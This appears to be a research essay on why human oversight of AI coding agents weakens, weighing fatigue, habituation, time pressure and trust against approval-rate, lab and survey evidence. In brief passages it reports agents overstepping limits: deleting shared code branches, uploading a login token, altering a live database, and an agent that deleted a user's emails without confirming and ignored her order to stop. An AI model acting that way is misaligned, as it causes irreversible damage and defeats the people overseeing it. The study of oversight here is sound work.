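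Evidence from longer turns is less clear. Anthropic found that the 99.9th-percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suggested that better models were not the only cause and that trust might be one of several others. In Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code records from the company's customers, the same measure rose above 150 minutes when a new model arrived and then settled near 90, within the range for the previous model. That temporary jump looks more like people trying out a new model than a steady growth in trust.

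Jellyfish also classified 83 percent of the longest turns as having low supervision, compared with 9 percent of shorter ones. It measures supervision as the share of a turn in which the human is actively involved, so it may not distinguish a developer who is silently watching the screen from one who is away from it.

None of these figures show unsanctioned delegation, because Anthropic and Jellyfish did not compare users' settings with their employers' rules.

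### The 93 percent approval rate

The argument that developers approve requests without thinking rests largely on one statistic, the share of permission prompts they accept. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a figure of 93 percent and describes "approval fatigue" as a state in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The August announcement puts the figure at 97 percent and suggests that many users are clicking reflexively.

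Careful and careless reviewers can have the same approval rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. A careful reviewer stops 90 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the other 980. She approves 931 harmless requests and 2 harmful ones, or 93.3 percent of the total. A careless reviewer would have the same rate if he read nothing and approved 93.3 percent of requests at random.

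| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests approved | 931 | 914 |
| Harmful requests approved | 2 | 19 |
| Total approved | 933 | 933 |
| Share of harmful requests missed | 10% | 93% |

The careless reviewer approves more than nine times as many harmful requests as the other. Only the miss rate, the share of harmful requests a reviewer approves, distinguishes the two.

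Anthropic measured the miss rate with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, a miss rate of 86.4 percent, close to the careless reviewer's. Testers who had already seen many prompts were less likely to catch the command. Fatigue, habituation and growing trust could each explain this.

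These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. Anthropic also used the result to justify its new default. Even so, a miss rate that high is much better evidence of poor checking than any approval rate.

People can miss a lot even in a short session. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people without professional software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar tasks. The day contained 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve each action let through about 40 percent of these seven. Fatigue from hours of reviewing can't explain this result, because there were only 18 decisions. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, since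 an action can go beyond the request without doing damage.

A high miss rate shows poor checking, but without a comparison of tired and rested reviewers, it can't show that fatigue is the cause.

### Routine successes and rare disasters

Even if developers delegate because the agent has earned their trust, that trust may not extend to the actions that matter most. Nearly everything an agent does is routine, so nearly all of a developer's evidence about it comes from routine actions. In Anthropic's February study, an estimated 0.8 percent of the actions sampled from other companies' software were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

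If the same share applied to a developer who had watched 1,000 actions without a failure, 992 of them would have been reversible and 8 irreversible. Under standard statistical assumptions, she could conclude with 95 percent confidence that reversible actions fail less than about 0.3 percent of the time, but only that irreversible ones fail less than about 31 percent of the time. The agent may be just as reliable at both, but eight successes are too few to show it.

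Anthropic's internal incident log contains failures of this rarer kind by the company's own agents. They have deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to agents taking initiative the user did not intend. An agent can write good code for months and still make such mistakes, because recognising the limits of an instruction is a separate ability.

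Developers seem to distinguish risky requests from routine ones, at least when an agent asks for permission. In a survey that Salerno and colleagues conducted after their interviews, 76.6 percent of the 107 people who answered the permission questions said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Only 31.8 percent said they watched an agent less after it had performed reliably. Fifty-seven percent were more willing to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor, but that trust could come from the vendor's reputation as well as from experience. Respondents described trusting agents selectively, which is harder under full auto-approve because the agent no longer stops at risky requests.

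A survey of 203 developers gives less reason to think that trust is selective. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) asked how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work only 2.1 percent. If developers mainly granted autonomy where agents had proved reliable or mistakes would do little harm, the kind of work should have mattered more. However, most of the variation was unexplained, and some of it could reflect individual developers' judgements about particular kinds of work.

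Developers who granted more autonomy also did not compensate by checking the remaining requests more closely. In 48 of 77 comparisons, they tended to approve actions without close review more often, and none of 110 comparisons linked greater autonomy to greater use of safeguards. The answers are self-reported, and some of those approvals may have been reasonable.

Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy. Reliability came up in 66 percent of the 175 answers they analysed, which supports the trust explanation. But in 59 percent of the answers, developers asked for limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of its actions or a way to undo them, none of which an agent's good record provides.

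### What interruptions show

Anthropic's case that experienced users are still supervising depends heavily on the increase in interruptions. Part of that increase may come from the switch to auto-approve, since a user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing approval, while a user on auto-approve has to interrupt it. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

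Longer turns could also make supervision look closer than it is. Suppose new users' turns contained five actions and experienced users' turns twelve, as in the June comparison of novices and experts. Interruptions in 5 and 9 percent of turns would then amount to 1.0 and 0.75 interruptions per 100 actions, so experienced users would interrupt more turns but step in less often per action. This is only an illustration, because task expertise is not the same as experience with Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted.

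Why people interrupt an agent matters more than how often they do it. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by the agent's being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). The common reasons listed did not include stopping a dangerous action, though some of the corrections may have done that. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, and 34 percent when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rare, so the lower figure isn't proof that developers neglect them. To find out whether monitoring works, researchers would need to know what share of harmful actions people stopped in time.

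People who actively supervise an agent can still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 participants, people overseeing an agent ran tests and inspected its output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

An interruption may also come too late. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

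## Do tired people rely on automation more?

Anthropic's test with planted commands did not compare tired people with rested ones. If tiredness makes operators hand over authority, the same operator should check less when tired than when rested.

In simulator studies, tired people did not consistently rely on automation more. After more than 20 hours awake, people checked an automated aid more thoroughly than they did by day. Over two hours of dull work, people followed an aid's advice less and less. Tired drivers, however, were more likely to let the car drive itself.

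### After twenty hours awake

Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the 2010 review of complacency and automation bias, ran the sleep-loss experiment with colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology. They had reason to expect more complacency at night because, in earlier experiments by Hockey's group, operators who had lost a night's sleep kept up their main task but gathered less information while doing it.

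In Berlin, 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within safe limits. When a part such as a valve failed, an alarm came on, and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. An automated aid showed every student a diagnosis. For half of them, it also carried out all the necessary steps once they confirmed the diagnosis, while the other half had to do the rest of the work themselves.

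The students could test each diagnosis against tank levels, valve flows and graphs of past readings. These stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers could record how much of the necessary evidence each student looked at.

Every student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 to 8 a.m., a week apart, and half did the night session first. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in each session, and a wrong one at the end of its last period of use in the second session.

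| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, from 1 (wide awake) to 7 (almost asleep) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of the needed readings checked | 92% | 97% |
| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The sleepy students also opened more of the readings, so slowness may not fully explain the extra three seconds. Among the students tested by day, those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had been checking less and less as the session went on. When it appeared, they looked at 61.5 percent of the readings they needed, while the nine who rejected it looked at all of them. Complacency therefore led to the commission errors, and it was more common among the students who were awake and comfortable.

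The extra care had drawbacks. The students rated the night session as more effortful, and they were slower at a side task in which they clicked an icon to confirm a communication link. For the last 40 minutes of each session, the researchers took the aid away. Students who had been using the more automated aid then took longer to identify faults at night than by day, but users of the simpler aid did not. These results fit Hockey's model if the students saw catching the aid's mistakes as part of their main task.

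Only 16 students faced the wrong diagnosis in each condition. If sleepiness made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. The order of the sessions also complicates the result, because the wrong diagnosis always came in the second session. Students who faced it at night had therefore learned to use the aid by day, while those who faced it by day had learned at four in the morning.

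In *Strategy development pilot study of sleep-restricted operators using small satellites with displays*, Schneider, Saenz-Otero and colleagues (2018) found that people who were well rested in their first session were better able to use extra cues on a display. Some of the Berlin students who accepted the wrong diagnosis by day may have learned less about the aid because they first used it when tired. The difference in readings checked is more reliable, because every student worked both sessions and half worked them in each order.

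The students may also have been only mildly impaired. In a reaction-time test before the night session, they were only about 5 percent slower than during the day. The Predator crews at Nellis slowed about twice as much over a single shift, though the tests may not be directly comparable. The Berlin result is good evidence that a moderately sleepy person can check more carefully than a rested one, but not evidence of what happens after a week of short nights.

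### At five in the morning

Staying up until 4 a.m. combines lost sleep with working at the body's low point. In the NASA-funded study *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the time of day. They had 49 people run the same life-support simulation at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., without keeping anyone up overnight.

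The 5 a.m. group again checked more, inspecting the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the 5 p.m. group. The gap was clear just before the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. The 5 a.m. group then took more steps to confirm that diagnosis than they had for the previous, correct one, while the 5 p.m. group took no more than before. This difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

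The early group checked more but did not make better decisions. On average, 17 percent of participants' repair orders were correct when the aid's diagnosis was wrong, compared with 89 percent when it was right, and the time of day made no significant difference to either figure. Click counts alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of how well each group supervised the aid.

Participants also did a separate exercise with four simultaneous tasks. They noticed 85 percent of the red warning lights at 5 p.m. but only 64 percent at 5 a.m. The decline occurred only when one of the other tasks was difficult. Earlier participants had rated watching for the lights as boring and unimportant, so it was the natural task to neglect. An engineer working at 5 a.m. might likewise study the command on her screen and miss a warning in another window.

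Clegg and colleagues concede that an early start was a weaker strain than they had expected. They had previously helped review the research on sleep loss and found that working during the body's night roughly tripled the harm that lost sleep did to performance. Since their participants had not been kept awake, the experiment may understate the effect of a real night shift.

A trial at Brigham and Women's Hospital, *Quantifying and Developing Countermeasures for the Effect of Fatigue-Related Stressors*, enrolled 22 people and finished in May 2018. According to the trial database MedPath, it was meant to test automation that adapts to a sleep-deprived operator and to examine how trust affects whether people use such help appropriately. Its registry summary, last updated in July 2018, gives no results.

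### Two hours of monotony

Doing a dull job for a long time can also tire people. In *The Impact of Automation Reliability and Operator Fatigue on Performance and Reliance*, Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues (2016) had 131 people supervise simulated drones for two hours with an automated aid. They relied on the aid less over time, and the decline was smaller when the aid was more reliable.

Wohleber's *Vigilance and Automation* (2019) gives a fuller account of the experiment. The participants were psychology students, each in charge of four drones that flew their routes automatically and sent back images. For some images, the students had to count the green diamonds on a map. For others, they had to decide whether the aid had correctly marked enemy tanks, which looked only slightly different from friendly ones, and then authorise or refuse a strike. The aid recommended an answer each time,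 and the students had 20 or 30 seconds to confirm or change it. The aid was right 86.7 percent of the time for one group and 60 percent of the time for the other.

The researchers made the work undemanding to induce passive fatigue, and the students' self-rated engagement fell steeply. Over time, the students agreed with the aid less often on the tank images and showed no clear trend on the diamonds. Wohleber had predicted that they would rely on the aid more as they tired, to save effort. At the start, they tended to agree with it more often than its accuracy justified, but by the end they agreed with it less often than they should have.

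This study measured reliance as the share of recommendations that a student confirmed, which is harder to interpret than the Berlin group's clicks. Suppose the aid is right about 87 of 100 tank images. A student who judges every image correctly will agree with it 87 times, one who confirms everything unread will agree 100 times, and one who picks answers at random will agree about 50 times. Agreement could therefore fall because students checked more carefully or because they stopped checking and guessed.

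Better checking is unlikely to explain the decline in agreement with the aid, because accuracy on the tank images also fell for much of the second hour. Random answers may explain some of the decline, but agreement did not closely track accuracy. Students who had the poor aid may also have learned to distrust it, which would be unrelated to fatigue. Wohleber suggests that judging the aid's advice had become one more job, and that tired students stopped doing it even though this made the task harder.

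The students dropped other work too, increasingly letting images expire unopened after about 45 minutes. Matthews's *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations* describes a similar pattern in an hour-long experiment with 101 students on the same simulator. When the workload was high, students who felt less engaged left more images unopened, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.31 for the two kinds of image. Their engagement was almost unrelated to how often they followed the aid, with correlations of 0.04 and −0.01.

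These students were neglecting the work rather than delegating it, because an unopened image expired. If the aid had gone ahead whenever nobody objected, the same lapse would have handed it the decision. How much authority a tired person gives away can therefore depend on what the system does when she doesn't respond.

*Automation Reliability and Other Contextual Factors in Multi-UAV Operator Selection* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2016) examined how individuals differ under fatigue. People with more video game experience were less stressed and relied less on an unreliable aid. They may have needed its poor advice less because they were better able to do the task themselves. Several of the researchers also worked on Wohleber's paper, so Lin's result is not independent support for Wohleber's.

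### Drivers who can hand over the wheel

The clearest laboratory evidence that tired people delegate more comes from driving. In *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2012) had people complete a monotonous 35-minute simulated drive. Some could switch on full automation when they wanted, and others had to drive throughout. Drivers who were fatigued before the drive were more likely to choose the automation.

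Neubauer and colleagues measured fatigue before the drivers made their choice, but did not make some drivers tired and keep others fresh. People who arrive tired may differ in other ways that could also lead them to choose automation, such as how much they dislike driving.

The group has described this result inconsistently. A slide by Matthews, comparing 44 drivers who used the automation with 49 who did not, links greater engagement before the drive to greater use, the opposite of the published finding. Wohleber's 2019 paper, which Matthews co-wrote, again cites the experiment as evidence that fatigued drivers are more likely to start automation. The slide is probably a mistake, but the discrepancy matters because this is the only experiment here that clearly supports the exhaustion explanation.

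Having the automation available did not relieve the fatigue and stress of the drive, and using it increased distress, especially in drivers prone to fatigue. When an emergency occurred during the last five minutes, with the automation unavailable, drivers who had been able to use it earlier were slower to start steering than those who had never had it.

Automation can also cause the tiredness. Matthews describes another simulator experiment in which some drivers dealt with wind gusts while others used full automation. Those with the automation became less engaged and were the slowest to brake and steer when a van pulled out. Matthews raises the possibility of a vicious circle, in which a tired driver hands over control, becomes less alert because there is nothing to do, and is then even less willing to take control back. The experiments did not track any driver through this whole cycle.

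Tesla has suggested automation to drowsy drivers on real roads. CleanTechnica (2025) quotes a post from 11 September 2025 about new messages in the company's cars, including "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." FSD, or Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can steer and brake, but Tesla tells drivers to remain attentive while using it. The message reportedly appears during manual driving when the cabin camera or lane sensors pick up signs of trouble. InsideEVs describes an owner's purported screenshot of a similar message about drifting out of lane, with an instruction for turning FSD on.

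Tesla's own manual gives safer advice in *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, which says that drivers who see the alert may consider stopping to rest before they continue.

American regulators objected to the messages. Topka, who directs the Office of Defects Investigation at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to Tesla in 2025 that promoting FSD to drowsy drivers was inconsistent with the company's manuals. She warned that the messages recommended FSD when the driver might be unable to supervise it continuously, and asked for a response by 30 September. Her message is in the file of an investigation that closed in March 2026, but that investigation was about crashes in poor visibility (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

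A year later, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act on misuse of Tesla's driving systems, according to *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026). He cited 43 videos, identified by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Electrek reports that he also argued that the drowsiness message was counterproductive.

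A driver who sleeps while FSD drives has given it more authority than Tesla's instructions allow, so the videos probably show unsanctioned delegation. They can't show why it happened. Some drivers may have turned FSD on because they were tired, while others may have dozed off because it left them little to do. The messages also don't show how many drowsy drivers followed the suggestion, which Tesla could learn from its own records.

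### Why the results differ

The experiments tired people in different ways and gave them different things to gain by relying on the machine.

| Experiment | Source of tiredness | What relying on the machine saved | What tired people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey's group | More than 20 hours awake | Looking up readings | Checked more |
| Clegg and colleagues | Working at 5 a.m. | Looking up readings | Checked more, but were no more accurate |
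| Wohleber and colleagues | Two hours of monotony | Studying an image | Agreed with the aid less and left more images unopened |
| Neubauer and colleagues | Fatigue before the drive | Driving the car | Chose automation more |

Sleep loss and monotony may have different effects on how much people rely on automation. A sleepy person knows she is likely to make mistakes and can compensate by being careful, as Manzey's group thought their students might have done. A bored person has no such warning and may not notice that she has stopped trying.

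Checking may also be a way to stay awake. The Berlin researchers suggested that their students clicked through the readings partly to stay active, and that people might do this only when they have little else to do. Some of Matthews's driving results fit this idea. Drivers who answered text messages reacted faster to an emergency after a period of automation, but slower after ordinary driving. But in another of his experiments, voice conversations and a trivia game kept drivers engaged without making them react faster, so activity doesn't always restore alertness.

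If that is why the Berlin students checked more, the effect depends on checking being interesting, as it is when tracing a leak through five connected systems. Reading another request to run the test suite involves no such puzzle and may make a sleepy developer sleepier.

The benefit people get from relying on the machine probably matters at least as much. The Berlin sessions lasted a fixed time, so a student who accepted every diagnosis without reading it would have saved some clicks but gone home no earlier. Neubauer's drivers could stop driving for five minutes at a time. An engineer who approves an agent's commands without reading them may get to bed an hour sooner, a larger benefit than any of these experiments offered.

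The researchers also told the Berlin students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and warned them to verify its diagnoses before ordering a repair. By day the students looked at 92 percent of the evidence, so they were unusually diligent to begin with. Clegg and colleagues gave a similar warning. Someone who has worked nights for years has probably heard such warnings many times, and has no researcher monitoring her clicks.

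Students may be a poor guide to professionals for other reasons. An experienced operator knows which readings matter and can check an alarm faster, so she has less to gain by skipping the check. She has also seen the system work properly far more often. The Berlin aid had been right 36 times before it failed, and many developers see that many harmless prompts in a day.

None of the four experiments varied the source of tiredness separately from the reward for relying on automation, so they cannot show whether Neubauer's drivers delegated more because they were bored or because automation spared them so much work. An experiment could settle this by keeping people awake overnight, letting half of them leave as soon as they finished the work, and giving everyone the same deliberately wrong recommendation.

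### Coding sessions and night shifts

An engineer called out of bed to fix a server with a coding agent most resembles the Berlin students. She is short of sleep, the problem is absorbing, and she knows a wrong command could do damage. She may well read the agent's commands more carefully than she would at noon. The Berlin results also suggest that she would be slower to answer other messages and worse at taking over by hand if the agent stops working. But unlike the students, she can finish sooner by checking less.

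A developer who spends a long afternoon approving small changes is more like Wohleber's students, but she has much less reason to start disagreeing with the automation. Nearly all of an agent's requests are harmless, while the drone aid was wrong at least one time in eight. Also, an image that a student ignored disappeared after half a minute, but a permission prompt doesn't, so the easiest way for her to avoid judging the agent is to press "allow".

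Turning on auto-approve is most like the choice Neubauer's drivers made. Auto-approve removes a whole task, not just one decision, and a tired person has the most to gain from it. But the drivers broke no rule by using the automation, while a developer whose employer forbids auto-approve has to weigh the relief against the risk of getting caught.

Night shifts in a control room or on a ward differ from all of these experiments because people work them repeatedly. Operators there often have long quiet periods as well as lost sleep, so boredom could make their attention drift even though sleepy people tend to check more. Clegg's participants missed the red lights at 5 a.m., which is a reason to worry about the quiet periods. A tired operator may carefully check every recommendation and still miss a failure if the system shows its errors only on a display that nobody considers important.

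## Why scrutiny of coding agents falls

A developer who has supervised coding agents for six months may read their work less closely than she did at first. She could be tired, used to the requests, or short of time, or she could have good reason to trust the agent. To study fatigue in a laboratory, researchers can keep people awake all night and record what they check. Studies of working developers rely on review records and self-reports.

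### What each explanation predicts

A night's sleep should reduce tiredness but not habituation or trust. If the developer is short of time, how well she checks should depend on how much work is waiting, so her checking could be as poor at nine on a busy morning as at six in the evening. The number of faults she misses helps to distinguish habituation from justified trust. If her trust is justified, the agent's work contains few faults, and she misses no more of them by checking less.

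| Explanation | Checking falls with | After a night's sleep | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Hours worked or awake | Checking recovers | More |
| Habituation | Similar requests already seen | Checking stays low | More |
| Time pressure | Length of the queue | Checking stays low until the queue shrinks | More |
| Justified trust | The agent's record of success | Checking stays low | No more than before |

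A researcher can tell these apart only by knowing when each review took place and how many faults the reviewer missed, which an approval rate doesn't show. Even with both, long-term exhaustion would be hard to identify, because someone who has slept badly for weeks won't recover in one night and may look habituated.

### Four hundred reviewers

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed coding agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub between January and July 2025. Each reviewer had handled at least ten of these pull requests, and together they wrote 11,429 reviews.

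The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1 percent of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8 percent in the later half. Fifty-two percent of the reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less so, and the rest did not change.

The researchers also sorted the reviews into tenths by how experienced the reviewer was at the time. Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points, from 27.9 percent in the first tenth to 42.4 percent in the last, and requests for changes halved, from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. This larger rise in approvals compares only the first and last tenths, and it may describe only the busier reviewers. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up on the same data, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) found almost identical results for each tenth using just the 173 people with 20 or more reviews. They describe the overall shift between the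 two halves as small.

Reviewers also left fewer inline comments, which are notes attached to particular lines of code. The number per review fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenths, from 1.01 to 0.79. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. The median time between when a pull request was opened and when it was reviewed grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

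Yu and colleagues think this combination best fits habituation under a growing workload, with pull requests waiting longer and then getting less attention. They argue that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected just as deeply. But the records don't show how long anyone spent reading, and comments are a poor measure of this because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write.

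Suppose an agent submits 100 pull requests, ten of them faulty, and a reviewer catches eight of the ten. If the reviewer catches fewer in a later batch, the agent may have improved, or the reviewer may have become careless.

| | At first | Better agent, relaxed reviewer | Same agent, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty pull requests | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Faults caught | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Pull requests approved | 92 | 99 | 97 |
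| Faults that get through | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Approvals rise and criticisms fall in both cases, as they did on GitHub. The GitHub records don't include the number of faults that get through, which falls in one case and more than triples in the other.

The approval rate can rise even if reviewers accept the same pull requests as before, because a reviewer on GitHub can review one pull request several times. About 60 percent of the reviews in the first tenth neither approved the pull request nor requested changes. A reviewer who comments three times before approving one pull request and once before approving the next has approved both, but her approval rate rises from one in four reviews to one in two.

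The follow-up also weakens the case for habituation. It examined 10,104 inline comments to test the prediction that they would become shorter and vaguer as reviewers stopped paying attention. Although reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, the comments averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last, and were about as likely to mention specific code and ask for action.

When compared using a language model that measures similarity of meaning, each person's later comments did differ from their earlier ones more than a random shuffle would produce, but the direction of change varied from person to person. A reviewer who moved to another part of the project would show the same kind of change.

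### Had the agents improved?

All four agents that Yu and colleagues compared received updates during 2025, so later pull requests may have deserved more approvals. The researchers could test this only indirectly. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so reviewers were not simply approving shorter changes.

They also collected reviews of 6,618 pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7 percent of the time and human code 37.8 percent of the time. The rate for agents' code had risen to 41.7 percent by July, while the rate for human code fell to 29.1 percent in June and 22.2 percent in July. The July figure for human code is based on only 207 reviews, and the follow-up reports no clear trend in the human rate.

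The rate for human-written code either fell or stayed flat, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everyone. This is also evidence against general exhaustion, because exhausted reviewers should approve their colleagues' code more readily too. It doesn't show whether the agents had improved.

Yu and colleagues then modelled each reviewer's approvals using both experience and the calendar date. Experience predicted approval, and the date hardly did. If the agents had simply improved month by month, the date should have predicted approval too. But experience also grows over time, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, which is very little data for separating the two effects.

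An agent's work can also improve as its reviewer gains experience. She may learn which tasks it does well and stop giving it the others, or her team may write better instructions for it. Her growing approval would then be justified, but it would still look like an effect of experience.

The results for individual agents are inconclusive. Approval of Copilot, GitHub's own agent, rose by 9.1 points. The changes for Devin (up 3.8), Codex (up 1.8) and Cursor (down 1.4) were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approval of Copilot, Devin and Codex rose by similar amounts, which suggests that the reviewers changed, but that comparison uses only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

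Yu and colleagues therefore did not control for better agents, and they acknowledge having no direct measure of the code's quality. According to the follow-up, the cleanest test would be to count the defects found after a project had accepted the code, but the dataset does not include them.

The study also can't show whether reviewers become less careful as they tire over a single evening. Its measure of experience builds up over weeks or months, with sleep in between, so ordinary tiredness would not make approvals rise steadily with experience. Exhaustion from a growing backlog might, but the link between longer waits and approval was weak and not statistically significant. GitHub records the time of every review, but the study did not compare reviews by hour or by how long the reviewer had been working.

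### What developers say about their own checking

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6 percent of the 107 people who answered the permission questions said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. Just under half said they read requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues suspect the real decline is larger, since people may not notice or admit it.

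Habituation and trust explain a decline in scrutiny over months of use about equally well, because someone familiar with an agent has seen both its prompts and its results many times. Such a decline does not look like tiredness that sleep would cure. Familiarity doesn't always make people careless, and one interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

Time pressure came up repeatedly. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. In the survey, 42.1 percent of respondents sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning "because of time, fatigue, or information overload". The survey combined these reasons in one answer, so it doesn't show how many did so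 because of fatigue.

Many of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reviewed an agent's code carefully but not its actions. Overall, 64 percent often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords, without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code and 67 percent among the rest, which was not a significant difference.

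A developer too exhausted to check anything would presumably neglect both the code and the prompts. But a moderately tired developer might neglect only the prompts, since Hockey's model predicts that people protect their main goal and save effort on lesser ones. If she sees the code as her job and the prompts as an interruption, she will neglect the prompts first.

Two of Wu's results are hard to explain by justified trust. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were also more likely than others to approve most types of action without close review.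 If developers based their trust on the agents' record and the harm a mistake could cause, both groups should have reviewed actions more closely. Still, hearing about an accident elsewhere may affect a developer less than seeing her own agent fail.

Some evidence suggests that strain affects what code developers accept. Half of those surveyed said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it demanding to handle approval requests and other interruptions, or to monitor agents while doing other work, were somewhat more likely to say so. These correlations were weak (0.22 and 0.24), and the other eight supervision activities showed no significant link. Wu and colleagues do not claim that the strain came first.

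### Reviewers who wanted to check more

The strongest evidence that something other than trust is reducing scrutiny comes from people who regret how little they check. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. About 240 to 320 people answered each question below, comparing their current reviewing with their reviewing before AI-assisted coding. The rest of each group reported no change or gave a neutral answer.

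| Change since AI-assisted coding | Yes, or more often | No, or less often |
|---|---|---|
| Code review is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| Has less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Had to review a change that was too large | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Found code that was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |

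Trust in the code can't explain much of the decline in scrutiny if reviewers were finding more mistakes, and more of them reported an increase in subtle errors than a decrease. Many also wished they had read the code more thoroughly, which they would have had no reason to wish if they had skimmed it because they trusted it.

Developers' answers suggest that workload is a reason. Fifty-six percent said it had become harder to keep up with the number of reviews, while 22 percent disagreed. One interviewee said of colleagues who submit code, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Others said that managers counted how much code people produced but made no allowance for reviewing it.

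These reviewers also felt more tired, but Newman and colleagues report the fatigue and the shallower reviews separately. They don't show that the most tired reviewers were the ones who cut their reviews short, and too many long pull requests could cause both. One interviewee, a developer who had been asked to stay in total control of AI-written code, described a more lasting loss of patience: "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

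Some of the change may be sensible. In the same survey, 71 percent said their reviews now focused more on higher-level concerns, such as whether a change was well designed, and interviewees said AI tools were fixing many small errors before a person saw the code. Such reviews would produce fewer notes on individual lines, so the drop in inline comments on GitHub could partly reflect a shift in what reviewers look for.

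The survey relied on self-reports, and people had to remember what reviewing was like before AI. Only 9 percent of those invited gave usable answers. Developers who were fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to take part, or they may have been too busy to respond.

### Reports of damaged files

Accidents could show whether weak checking does harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about coding agents and people's files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, such as wiped drives and lost documents. The others describe demonstrated attacks, or weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone.

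Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, auto-approve had let the action through, often in what developers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt lacked the information the user needed to decide. A few reports involved both problems. The AI model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the software that runs the model and is supposed to restrain it contributed to 218.

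Zhong and colleagues attribute the use of auto-approve to fatigue, since users may otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. This is their interpretation, as they did not measure fatigue. They had no category for tired users, so someone who switched off the prompts after a 14-hour day would count the same as someone who did so to save time.

The reports also can't show how much auto-approve adds to the risk. It contributed to 28 percent of them, but in Anthropic's figures, users ran between 20 and just over 40 percent of sessions on full auto-approve, depending on their experience. If other agents' users did the same, auto-approve would be about as common in the damage reports as in ordinary use. The comparison is rough because people mostly publicise the worst accidents and many of the reports describe flaws that had caused no accident.

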